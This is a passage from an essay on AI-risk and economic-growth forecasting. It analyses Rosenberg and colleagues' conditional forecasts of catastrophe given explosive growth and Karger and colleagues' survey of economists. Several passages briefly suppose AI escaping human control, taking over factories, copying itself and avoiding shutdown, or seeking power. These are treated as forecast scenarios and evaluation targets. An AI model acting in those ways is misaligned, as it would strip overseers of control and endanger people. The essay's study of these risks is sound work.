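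A rough calculation shows that slow adoption matters more for the forecast than bottlenecks do. In Tadepalli's version of the bottleneck argument, output quadruples if AI can do unlimited amounts of half of all tasks. If that change took five years, output would grow by about 32% a year. If it took 40 years, it would add only about 3.5% a year. A sceptic who expects people to keep half of all tasks therefore also needs a reason to expect slow adoption to rule out a year of 15% growth. Many sceptics had such a reason, but Rosenberg and colleagues don't quote anyone who worked out how slow adoption would have to be.

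The concerned participants summarised the case against explosive growth as an argument from base rates. One wrote that many historical comparisons "point hard against transformative growth". Another said such growth would require developments far beyond anything seen before.

### Would explosive growth be a good or a bad sign?

If explosive growth happened, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four wouldn't change it. The split runs through both groups:

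| If growth exceeds 15% in some year by 2070 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Would raise their risk estimate | 5 | 5 |
| Would lower it | 2 | 6 |
| Would leave it unchanged | 4 | 0 |

Two concerned participants, Vincent and Stella, show how far apart people can be who agree that the danger is serious. Their answers imply these estimates:

| | Vincent | Stella |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of explosive growth by 2070 | 35% | 52% |
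| Risk of catastrophe now | 30% | 10% |
| Risk if such growth happens | 60% | 1% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 13.9% | 19.8% |

Vincent gives explosive growth a 35% chance. He puts the risk from AI at 60% if it happens and 13.9% if growth stays ordinary, for a weighted average of about 30%. Stella gives explosive growth a 52% chance and puts the risk at 1% if it happens and 19.8% if it doesn't, for an average of about 10%. The current gap of 20 percentage points would widen to 59 if explosive growth arrived and shrink to about six if growth stayed ordinary, in which case Stella would be the more worried of the two.

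Vincent reasons that economically useful AI and catastrophically dangerous AI have a lot in common, so explosive growth would show that the dangerous kind was close. But Vincent also thinks companies will be slow to adopt AI, so it could become very dangerous while growth is still gradual. Vincent therefore puts the risk at 13.9% even without explosive growth.

Stella starts from the question's rule that world output excluded production by AI outside human control. The answer could therefore be "yes" only if people had built AI that could produce 15% growth in a year and had kept control of it. Stella argues that a catastrophe would then have to come from a later, more powerful system that escaped the control methods that had worked on the earlier AI, even though the earlier AI could help improve those methods.

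The exclusion strongly supports Stella's reading. If an AI system took over factories and doubled world output, an ordinary growth model would show explosive growth, but it wouldn't count under the question's definition. The risk after explosive growth of any kind could therefore be much higher than the risk after growth that people control. Multiplying a growth model's forecast by Stella's 1% would combine two different events.

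Another concerned participant, Xander, thought a year of 15% growth would almost certainly mean that superintelligent AI existed and hadn't killed everyone during that year. If that growth occurred, Xander would lower a risk estimate of 35% to about 25%. Like Stella, Xander treated growth as evidence about the world rather than as a cause of safety. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants answered the conditional questions this way.

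The sceptics also disagreed about how explosive growth would change their risk estimates, though the changes were tiny. Ash gave explosive growth a 2% chance and would raise the risk estimate from 0.1% to 0.5% if it happened. Dean gave it an 11% chance, the highest in the group, and would lower the estimate from 1% to 0.7%. Flint was one of the four who would not change their estimates, arguing that extinction would come from AI with the wrong goals and that growth is weak evidence about an AI's goals.

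### How much would the answer matter to each person?

Rosenberg and colleagues used a measure called value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own forecast. It depends on how likely each answer is and how far that answer would move them:

value of information = P(C) × D(C) + P(not C) × D(not C)

C is the event in the question, here explosive growth. D is the distance between the person's present risk estimate, p, and the estimate they would hold after learning the answer, q:

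D = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is zero if the estimate doesn't move and gets larger the further it moves. For Vincent, using natural logarithms, D is about 0.19 if explosive growth happens and 0.07 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a value of about 0.11.

To interpret that number, the researchers compare it with the maximum, the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. For Vincent, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, the maximum is about 0.61, and the growth question provides roughly 19% of it. For Stella, the figure is about 18%. The question is about equally informative for both of them, even though they would draw opposite conclusions from it.

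The concerned group's median was 8.93% of the maximum, the highest for any question in the project. The next highest was 2.43%, for a question about whether leading researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend) would halve their risk estimates by 2030. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of 11 from the same participants, the growth question scored higher than almost every other question in every sample.

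The comparison isn't quite fair, because the growth question resolves in 2070 and the others in 2030. Forecasters expect to learn more about the rest of the century from the next 47 years than from the next seven, so part of the growth question's lead may come from its later resolution date.

The sceptics' median was just 0.02% of the maximum. Comparing each value with the person's own maximum already allows for how little room the sceptics' risk estimates leave for change. The remaining difference comes from how unlikely they thought explosive growth was and how little most of them would react to it. Even for Ash, one of the two sceptics to whom the question mattered most, the value would be only about 1% of the maximum.

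So by each group's own estimates, an accurate growth model could have been very useful to the concerned group but almost useless to most of the sceptics. A sceptic with these beliefs has little reason to spend a week studying growth models to improve a forecast of catastrophe.

### Why the answer would widen the gap

Unlike value of information, which concerns one person, value of discrimination measures how much two people can expect the answer to a question to shrink the gap between their forecasts. It equals their current disagreement minus their average disagreement after learning the answer, so it is negative if they can expect the gap to grow.

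The two people usually disagree about how likely each answer is, so Rosenberg and colleagues use a compromise probability in the calculation. They convert each person's probability of the event into odds, multiply the two odds and take the square root. For Stella and Ash, the odds of explosive growth are about 1.08 and 0.02, which gives compromise odds of 0.15, or a probability of 13%.

The researchers measure disagreement with logarithms, as they do for value of information. Percentage points give the same sign in the two examples below and are easier to follow:

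| | Stella and Ash | Vincent and Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between their risk estimates now | 9.9 points | 29.9 points |
| Gap if explosive growth happens | 0.5 points | 59.5 points |
| Gap if it doesn't | 19.7 points | 13.8 points |
| Compromise probability of such growth | 13% | 9% |
| Average gap after learning the answer | 17.2 points | 18.1 points |

Ash's view barely changes in any of these cases, so the gap depends almost entirely on the concerned participant. The compromise probability of explosive growth is low for both pairs, so the future without it gets most of the weight. In that future, Stella becomes more worried and moves further from Ash's view, while Vincent becomes less worried and moves closer to it.

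Across all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the median value of discrimination for the growth question was −5.34% of the maximum. The median is probably negative because six of the 11 concerned participants, who account for 66 of the 121 pairs, reacted in the same direction as Stella. The group is so small that the median might well have been positive if one of those six had reacted like Vincent instead.

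A question closer to takeoff models did better. It asked whether the computing power needed to match the best result on a major AI test would fall 100-fold within a single month before 2030. The concerned group put this at 15% and the sceptics at 2%. Nearly everyone agreed that such a fall would be a bad sign, because it would probably mean that AI was improving itself. If it didn't happen, the concerned group's median risk estimate would drop from 25% to about 23%, so the median pair could expect to disagree slightly less.

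A participant could answer this question directly with a takeoff model. In the earlier worked example with fixed computing power, a λ of 1 and a β of 0.5, software improves 100-fold in a month about 20 months after AI takes over the research. With a λ of 0.6, software efficiency would first have to double about 50 times, a factor of around 10¹⁵, which is almost certainly more than is possible on the same chips. The forecast depends heavily on λ, which nobody had measured well, but a participant could at least have seen which assumptions a "yes" required.

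The question expected to reduce disagreement most was about AI behaviour, namely whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, the expected reduction was only 5.35%, which would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of this would come from the concerned person becoming less worried if testers found no such abilities. The sceptics said a positive finding would raise their median risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they put the chance of such a finding at only 1%.

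### A smaller rise in growth

The researchers also asked whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year between 2023 and 2030. The concerned group put the chance at 25% and the sceptics at 10%. The median participant in each group said the answer wouldn't change their risk estimate at all.

Participants had only ten minutes, so their written reasons were short. More than half of each group saw the question as irrelevant to AI risk. Several said 4% growth wouldn't be very unusual, since the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. One thought such growth would be ambiguous even if AI caused it, because it could mean either that AI was safe enough to use widely or that it was becoming more powerful.

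A median of zero somewhat overstates the agreement. Four of the eight concerned participants who answered would become more worried if growth passed 4%. With an even number of answers, the researchers used the lower of the two middle values, which here was zero. Of the nine sceptics who answered, two would become more worried and seven wouldn't change their estimates.

The difference from the 15% question makes sense, because ordinary economic changes can produce 4% growth in one country but have never produced 15% growth worldwide. In many growth models, growth would reach 4% before it exploded, so a forecaster who trusted such a model might treat 4% as an early warning, while one who expected a sudden explosion in software wouldn't.

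### Models and numbers in the discussions

Rosenberg and colleagues reproduce six exchanges between participants, chosen to show what the discussions were like. The most explicit use of growth models in the project is in the exchange about whether AI progress would speed up rapidly once AI could do AI research.

Kim, a sceptic, began by arguing that many technologies help to improve themselves without causing an explosion. Trucks deliver parts for trucks, for example, and computers help engineers design better computers. Kim distinguished "subcritical" feedback, which dies down, from "supercritical" feedback, which keeps accelerating. In takeoff models, this is the difference between r below 1 and r above 1. But Kim didn't estimate which kind of feedback AI would produce, and in most of the examples people still did the research.

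Kim also argued that companies could already hire a thousand times as many people to research AI, since the world has millions of very clever people, but they don't because it would be too expensive. If an AI that can do this research costs about as much as a human researcher, inventing it needn't change the pace of research. Kim accepted that the conclusion would be different if AI were much cheaper.

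Xander replied that in growth models, extra resources raise living standards once, but faster population growth keeps improving technology. AI would restore an old feedback loop in which more people produced more ideas and more ideas supported more people. The loop would run much faster with AI because building a data centre takes less time than raising a child. Xander linked to an interview in which Davidson explains a quantitative model of explosive growth, and cited the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. According to Xander, Hanson used growth models to argue that an economy of digital minds could double every few weeks.

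Xander clearly cited models and borrowed their reasoning, but didn't run one. Xander gave no values for the returns to research or the elasticity of substitution, and a doubling every few weeks is too far beyond the 15% threshold to help anyone choose between, for example, a 20% and a 60% chance of passing it. Citing the models also didn't lead Xander to see growth as a danger sign, since Xander is the participant who would cut a 35% risk estimate to 25% if explosive growth happened.

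Xander pointed out that GPT-4 cost six cents for about 650 words and could write a long program for a dollar or two. Chan and colleagues later equated 500,000 tokens with roughly a researcher's working day. At GPT-4's price, that many tokens would have cost about $30. GPT-4 couldn't do a researcher's job, but the low price shows that Kim's assumption of equal cost was a weak point in the argument.

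Dean, another sceptic, pointed to the limited supply of chips. Dean was 90% confident that OpenAI couldn't run millions of copies of GPT-4 continuously, and estimated that doing so would take more than 10% of all the data-centre chips sold in the previous year. Dean also argued that manufacturers probably couldn't increase production fivefold and that new data centres would take years to build. This was a reasonable objection in 2023, but Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can now run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Dean's argument therefore applies better to the computing power needed for experiments than to the number of AI researchers a company could run.

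The three had identified several of the inputs that matter most in a takeoff model: whether feedback is strong enough, what AI labour costs and how far chips limit it. Each offered a few figures and a general conclusion, rather than putting ranges on these inputs and comparing the results. Kim's last reply was that Google could afford many more AI researchers but had chosen not to hire them, so it evidently didn't expect high returns.

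In another exchange, Pascal, a concerned participant, did use growth rates in an argument about extinction. Pascal asked whether an AI could kill everyone using less than 0.1% of its resources, since it might then do so even if it gained very little. Pascal thought this unlikely if AI raised world output by 15% a year for 30 years, making the economy about 66 times as large, without inventing any radical new technology. If output grew by 30% a year instead, the economy would be more than 2,000 times as large, and Pascal thought such an AI fairly likely to be able to do it. Flint, whose risk estimate didn't depend on the growth question, agreed that AI would be more worrying if it could exterminate people easily.

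Pascal's calculation isn't a growth model, because it applies compound interest to a growth rate without explaining that rate. But it does use a growth model's output, as a measure of how much power AI might command. It also suggests that the 15% threshold is too low to separate dangerous futures from safer ones. Pascal expected any catastrophe to follow a rise from 15% growth to more than 100% within about ten years.

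Formal work also came up in an argument about whether AI would seek power. A sceptic thought that ordinary training methods would prevent this. Wesley, from the concerned group, replied by citing a mathematical paper on the conditions under which AI agents tend to seek power, but accepted that it wasn't a general proof of AI risk. The paper bears on whether powerful AI would be dangerous, but it doesn't provide a probability.

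### How firm are the conditional forecasts?

Both measures depend on people knowing how they would react to future events, and Rosenberg and colleagues found reasons to doubt that they do. The concerned participants generally said new AI policies wouldn't affect their estimates much, but during the project several of them lowered their estimates because governments had started to take AI seriously.

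Answers could also change a lot with more thought. Researchers asked the concerned group to estimate the risk if two AI disasters happened before 2030, the second worse than the first. The median estimate was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% when the researchers asked again and allowed about an hour. The respondents weren't exactly the same, but the median participant went from thinking the disasters would make them more worried to thinking they would make them less worried.

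Participants thought about the growth question for an hour, and their answers to it were at least arithmetically possible. Elsewhere, the researchers had to drop 13 of 647 sets of forecasts because the numbers contradicted each other or implied certainty. They used participants' other answers to calculate the risk if an event didn't happen, rather than asking for it directly, so an error in any of those answers also affects the calculated risk.

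There is also no record of how accurate anyone is at conditional forecasts about events decades away. Each group had 11 people, all chosen for their views, so the results can't show how common those views are among superforecasters or AI experts. The split over growth is better supported than the exact medians, because several people on each side gave reasons that fit their forecasts.

### Theory against historical comparison

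Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the deepest disagreement was over what counts as good evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, and they were more willing to follow an argument through several steps without direct evidence for each one.

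Each group could make the outcome the other expected look unlikely by listing the many events it required. Sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities. Teshi, a concerned participant, did the same with everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive. The arithmetic is equally valid in both cases, and the result depends on which outcome the forecaster treats as the default.

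A growth or takeoff model is a theoretical argument with several steps, so the sceptics' general distrust of such arguments probably extended to it. Blake, a sceptic, said in one call that "reality usually overwhelms theory, unless the theory is well grounded in math". Growth models are mathematical, but that may not satisfy someone like Blake, who also complained that researchers can't test theories of AI risk by observation.

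Explosive growth is also hard to forecast from historical comparisons, because the base rate depends on how far back a forecaster looks. Participants mentioned the Industrial Revolution, the effect of earlier technologies on growth and the extinction of other species as possible comparisons. To choose between them, a forecaster needs some theory of which past events AI resembles.

The sceptics and the concerned group also trusted different people. The most informative 2030 question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters as a group would raise their median estimate of extinction risk to at least 5%. For the concerned group, it was whether leading alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their own estimates at all if this happened. They might react similarly to a growth model from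 researchers whose judgement they already doubted, especially if they couldn't check its inputs.

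## Do economists apply growth models when they forecast the effects of AI?

Economists who forecast AI's effects use ideas from growth theory, but few seem to apply the models that predict explosive growth. Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists to suppose that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030. The median economist then forecast US growth of 3.5% a year for 2045–2049, whereas models that assume full automation give 18% to 30%. In their written reasons, the economists largely discussed how slowly companies adopt new technology.

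The survey covers the economy, not catastrophe, but it still bears on AI risk because growth models are built to forecast growth and economists are the people best placed to use them. If economists rarely rely on models of explosive growth even to forecast growth, forecasters of AI risk may well rely on them less. This inference is weak, though, since people who worry about AI may have sought out such models even though most economists haven't.

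### The survey and its scenarios

Karger and colleagues collected answers between October 2025 and February 2026. Besides the economists, their final sample included 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey. The economists should know growth theory well, because 43 came from a group that had published on economic growth or technological change, and another 24 had written about the economics of AI. Two of the survey's designers, Basil Halperin and Phil Trammell, have built growth models of AI.

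Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 and gave each a probability. The averages were:

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
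| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and participants were reminded in the instructions that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay its use.

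These probabilities are partly forecasts of opinion, because participants had to predict which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match in 2030. They also saw an earlier group of experts' forecast of how such a panel would split: 29.8% for slow progress, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The economists gave moderate progress 47.4%, almost the same as the earlier group's figure, but gave slow progress more weight than that group did.

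### The growth forecasts

Participants forecast average US growth over two five-year periods, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario. The medians were:

| Annual growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, everything considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
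| 2045–2049, everything considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 2045–2049, rapid scenario, rate with a 10% chance of being exceeded | 7.0% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The economists were more optimistic than most official forecasters. Karger and colleagues compare the economists' forecast of 2.5% growth for 2025–2029 with nine other forecasts, from institutions such as the International Monetary Fund. Eight of the nine lie between 1.9% and 2.1%. But the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is lower than US growth between 1951 and 1973, which averaged about 4.1%.

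No group's median forecast is close to the 15% growth in the XPT's question or Davidson's 30%. Some individuals forecast much higher growth than their group's median. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of at least 10% growth for 2045–2049, and a quarter of the economists gave at least a one-in-ten chance of such growth.

The growth question didn't cover the years from 2030 to 2044, so explosive growth confined to those years wouldn't appear in the answers. Some economists did expect a temporary boost. One wrote that growth would be fastest while companies were adopting AI, and would be much lower in 2045–2050 if adoption had finished by then. Another expected most of the gains to be realized within 25 years. A forecast of 3.5% growth for the late 2040s therefore doesn't show that an economist ruled out explosive growth altogether.

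### How the forecasts compare with growth models

The rapid scenario makes weaker assumptions about AI than Korinek and Suh's model, which gives growth of 18%, or GATE, which gives 30%. In the scenario, AI surpasses people at most but not all tasks, and the remaining tasks could limit output. AI also only has to match the cost of human work, whereas explosive growth requires machine work to become abundant. Companies also may not use what AI can do. The economists expected generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050 in this scenario.

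These differences would explain low growth in 2030 better than low growth in the late 2040s, because by then AI developers would have had at least 14 more years to automate the remaining tasks and cut costs.

By a rough calculation, the economists' growth forecasts imply little automation. If growth follows their medians, the US economy in 2050 is about 40% larger in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. In the earlier bottleneck examples, unlimited machine work at least doubles output if it covers half of all tasks, and in Tadepalli's version it multiplies output by 100 if it covers 90%. A 100-fold rise over 20 years is growth of about 26% a year. Someone who accepted this arithmetic could forecast 3.5% growth only by assuming that AI does far less work than it could.

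The economists' other answers fit that assumption. In the rapid scenario, their median forecasts for 2050 are that 55% of adults are in the labour force, compared with about 62% now, and that unemployment is 6%. Workers still receive 45% of output, down from about 55%, and the typical household's real income rises from about $81,000 to $100,000. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, by contrast, wages fall by about 85%.

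The forecasts are also roughly consistent with one another. Growth in output equals growth in output per hour plus growth in hours worked. The economists expected output per hour to rise by 4.0% a year in the late 2040s and participation to fall by about 0.4% a year after 2030. Together these give output growth of about 3.6% a year before any change in population, close to the 3.5% they forecast. A growth model with slow adoption and plenty of human work could produce the same figures. The low forecasts therefore show that most of the economists didn't accept the inputs that lead to explosive growth, but not that they ignored growth models.

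The economists' forecasts look much more like estimates of what today's AI will do. For 2045–2049, their forecast under the rapid scenario is one percentage point higher than their main forecast and 1.5 points higher than their forecast under the slow scenario. In the published estimates that Cunningham collected, Goldman Sachs expected generative AI to add about 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade, leaving out robots and most physical work. The OECD expected 0.4 to 1.3 points in the countries most exposed to AI. It is odd that AI able to surpass people at most tasks would add about as much as today's AI, unless most of its effect comes before 2045.

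Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, also doubts the high forecasts. Cunningham quotes him as saying he doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Erdil expected such growth to take longer and was uncertain about the model itself.

### The reasons economists gave

Karger and colleagues list the most common themes in the rationales but publish no counts. The main themes in the economists' rationales about growth were productivity gains from AI, historical growth trends, delays in adoption, economic and political problems, extreme outcomes in the rapid scenario, and demographics.

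Economists who expected powerful AI to have only a modest effect most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity. One noted that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity, but expected AI to spread faster. Another agreed, because most companies can rent computing power instead of building their own. Economists also cited an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change. Some thought shortages of energy, chips and data centres would limit how quickly companies could use AI, however capable it was.

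The comparison with electricity gives a base rate for how long adoption takes. Economists could use it to set the speed of automation in a growth model, but those whose rationales appear in the paper used it directly to justify forecasts close to past growth. This is reasonable if AI spreads as earlier technologies did. It is less convincing if AI can run a company, because new companies could then use it from the start without waiting for old ones to reorganise.

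Growth theory is easier to see in the forecasts of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. Many forecasters reasoned that AI needs huge investment in data centres and power, so much of the gain in output per worker would come from more capital. In a standard growth model, that lowers total factor productivity relative to output per worker. Here the theory helped them divide up a forecast of productivity, but it didn't give them an estimate of how much AI would raise output.

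One economist took numbers from a formal model. Total factor productivity had historically grown about 0.45 times as fast as labour productivity. The economist lowered this ratio to 0.4 for the years to 2030 and raised it to 0.5 for 2050, citing a model of the "productivity J-curve" by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In that model, companies adopting a new technology spend heavily on training and new ways of working. Official statistics don't count this spending as investment, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later. If labour productivity grew by 3% a year, the lower ratio would cut the forecast for total factor productivity growth to 2030 from 1.35% to 1.2% a year. The model clearly changed the forecast, but it is about measurement and has no bearing on whether AI could cause explosive growth.

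Another economist wrote that AI would help people find ideas faster, but that the complexity of science might rise exponentially. These are the two opposing forces in the Jones equation, but the economist didn't estimate either one. Even in the rapid scenario, the economist forecast total factor productivity growth of 2% a year for 2045–2050.

### Which models they named

Karger and colleagues print 18 rationales, nine about GDP growth and nine about total factor productivity. Economists wrote ten of them and superforecasters wrote eight. None mentions Korinek and Suh's model, GATE or any other growth model of full automation.

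Some forecasts have weaker links to models. One superforecaster started from an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could make GDP up to 14% higher by 2030. Another relied on a growth model indirectly, by taking a baseline from official projections, including those of the Congressional Budget Office. The office uses a standard growth model for its long-run forecasts, but AI plays little part in that model.

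A third superforecaster expected AGI by 2050, citing Cotra's biological anchors and "Epoch AI's compute-centric model", which is probably the Direct Approach, since that model is named in a very similar rationale about jobs. This forecaster also gave a 40% chance that humanity would go extinct if anyone developed AGI. The instructions told participants to enter growth of −100% if human economic activity ceased, and the forecaster did so for the lowest tenth of outcomes. Combined with a better than even chance of AGI by 2050, the 40% implies a risk of extinction of more than 20%. The forecaster drew on models for the date of AGI but gave no source for the 40%.

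At least one economist also entered −100%, explaining that the risk of a catastrophic outcome by 2050 was at least 10%. The same economist saw a substantial chance that faster research would drive an AI takeoff between 2030 and 2050, which matches the reasoning in the takeoff models but uses none of their numbers.

We can't reliably estimate how common such reasoning is from these examples. A language model scored the rationales for clarity, evidence and quality of argument, and the researchers printed the three best from each of the high, medium and low forecast groups. For GDP growth, that meant nine out of 99. Scoring for evidence should favour rationales that cite research, so the absence of explosive-growth models is a little more informative, but the sample is tiny.

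The list of common themes has a different weakness, which is that its themes are causes of growth, such as adoption delays, rather than forecasting methods. So the language model that tagged each mention would probably have filed a reference to GATE under productivity gains from AI. Counting mentions also gives a passing remark the same weight as the consideration that decided the forecast.

### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

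Better takeoff models might bring forecasters closer together if they disagree mostly about how quickly AI will improve, but growth models are more relevant if they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham thought they disagreed about AI progress, writing "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote.

This describes many published forecasts well. Acemoglu's very low estimate assumes that companies automate only 4.6% of tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh's 18% estimate assumes that AI eventually does every task. But their economics also differs, because Acemoglu's formula has no feedback from AI to research or investment.

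To test the claim on their respondents, Karger and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the forecasts came from each kind of disagreement. They first fitted a bell curve to each person's low, central and high forecasts of growth, once for the overall forecast and once for the rapid scenario.

Next they worked out what each person must expect if rapid progress doesn't happen. If someone's central forecast is 2.5% overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario, and they give that scenario a 14% chance, their forecast without rapid progress must be (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3) ÷ 0.86, or about 2.4%. This step combines the slow and moderate scenarios into one. The researchers dropped sets of answers that this step showed to be incoherent. According to a table in the paper, they dropped 7% of economists' growth forecasts for 2030 and 16% for 2050, while the main text gives a range of 11% to 21% across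 all the economic questions.

They then pooled the curves and divided the total variance, a measure of how widely the outcomes spread, into four parts. For the economists' growth forecasts, the shares were:

| Source of variance | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
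| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. About 98% of the variance that comes from disagreement between forecasters is about how much growth a given scenario would bring. AI experts and superforecasters show the same pattern. The economists who thought rapid progress more likely forecast slightly higher growth, but their forecasts overlapped heavily with everyone else's.

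The method could have produced a different result. In a hypothetical example in the paper, two forecasters expect growth of 6% to 8% with rapid progress and 2% to 2.4% without it, and the difference between scenarios accounts for 89% of the variance. The real economists expected the scenario to matter far less.

That expectation explains most of the finding. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about 0.9 percentage points to growth, this 13-point difference in probability changes the overall forecast by only 0.12 points. If rapid progress meant growth of 30%, as in GATE, the same difference would change the forecast by nearly four points. Cunningham's view could therefore hold for people who accept models of explosive growth but not for these economists. The result is also indirect evidence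 that few of them used such a model.

### Is the division fair?

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios favours the conclusion of Karger and colleagues, because disagreement about which of the two will happen then counts as disagreement within a scenario. The economists disagreed widely about which was more likely, but their median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were close, at 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. A rough calculation therefore suggests that combining the scenarios accounts for only about one of the 16.1 percentage points. Disagreement about growth in the rapid scenario alone accounts for 5.6 points, which is still far more than 0.3.

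A harder problem is that two people can imagine different AI when they read the same scenario. One may picture excellent software but clumsy robots in the rapid scenario, while another expects both to be excellent. Karger and colleagues accept that some disagreement about AI could therefore look like disagreement about economics. They think the effect is small, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics than described.

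This answer is fairly convincing for 2030 but not for 2050. The scenarios don't specify how AI develops after 2030, so participants made different assumptions. One economist expected AI to reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 in every case. Another expected capabilities to level off somewhere, and thought the state of AI in 2030 would have "very little bearing" on its state in 2050. The calculation counts these disagreements about AI as disagreements about the economy. The evidence against Cunningham is therefore much weaker for the late 2040s, when explosive growth is more plausible.

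In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a shorter version of the main survey's questions. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but both groups forecast growth of 2.5% for 2025–2029. Economists' beliefs about AI progress apparently had little effect on their near-term growth forecasts, although this is only a partial check because the two groups also differed in other ways.

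### A participant's objections

Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who also took part in the XPT, criticised the results in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). He had no record of his answers to this survey, but reported his answers to the February panel, which were a 49% chance of rapid progress and US growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. At that rate the economy would be about 260 times as large after 20 years, compared with 1.6 times at the superforecasters' median of 2.5%.

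McCluskey did use a growth model, from Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which describes economic history as a series of phases, each growing much faster than the last. McCluskey cites it as one reason to think growth is more likely to speed up than to slow down. The post doesn't show how McCluskey got from the model to 32%. McCluskey's range was also wide, with a 10% chance of growth below 11% and a 10% chance of growth above 85%.

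McCluskey's main argument, which resembles Xander's in the 2023 debate, is that human-level AI would affect growth like a very rapid rise in population. McCluskey saw no sign that other participants had considered this. At least one came close, an economist who thought a takeoff was possible because research would speed up. But the rationales that Karger and colleagues print contain little else like it, and many of the common reasons for modest growth assume that people will still do most of the work.

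McCluskey thinks separating AI's capabilities from its adoption makes sense for a few years at most. Once AI can run most of a company, new firms can replace those that are slow to adopt it, and the usual difficulty of hiring staff matters much less. Adoption then depends on capability, so past technologies are a poor guide to how fast AI will be adopted. This is the best reply to the comparison with electricity, but regulation, energy and the time it takes to build robots still limit adoption.

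McCluskey also thought participants had stayed too close to the most obvious base rates, and suspected that many forecasts would prove about ten times too low. Karger and colleagues had already raised the possibility that participants relied too much on base rates, noting that the survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions. A forecaster who sees decades of growth at 2% to 4% on a chart may hesitate to enter 20%, whatever model they have in mind.

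### Who answered, and what the format left out

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. The rate was lower in the AI industry, where Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, counts 30 participants from a list of 2,209 names that included some duplicates. He wondered whether the employees who expected the least from AI were the most willing to take time away from work for the survey.

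The researchers partly corrected for this among the economists by giving more weight to the experience levels and continents with lower response rates. This changed the growth forecasts by a small to moderate amount. Weighting can't correct for differences in belief between people of similar experience, and the researchers didn't attempt it for the AI experts. The February panel is somewhat reassuring because its 126 AI experts had a median forecast of 6.0% for long-run growth in the rapid scenario, not far above the 5.3% in the main survey, but they had also volunteered. Only two of the final 69 economists came from the group of famous economists the researchers had tried to recruit.

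Another complaint was that participants couldn't answer "none of these". Critics raised it about LEAP, which uses the same three-scenario format, but it also applies to the main survey, where the three probabilities had to add up to 100%. Someone who expected superintelligence by 2030 had to count it as rapid progress, along with AI that barely fit that scenario's description. Karger and colleagues told participants to choose the best overall match, and they acknowledge that the format may not capture the most extreme expectations of rapid progress.

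They also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the variance. A forecast of 30% growth therefore added no more to the measured disagreement than a forecast of 10%, even though a forecaster who applied a model such as GATE would be most likely to give an answer above 10%. In the pooled forecasts for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario, about 5% of the economists' probability and 10% of the AI experts' lay above the cap. The cap doesn't affect the medians.

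## Who does base forecasts on formal models, and do their disagreements narrow?

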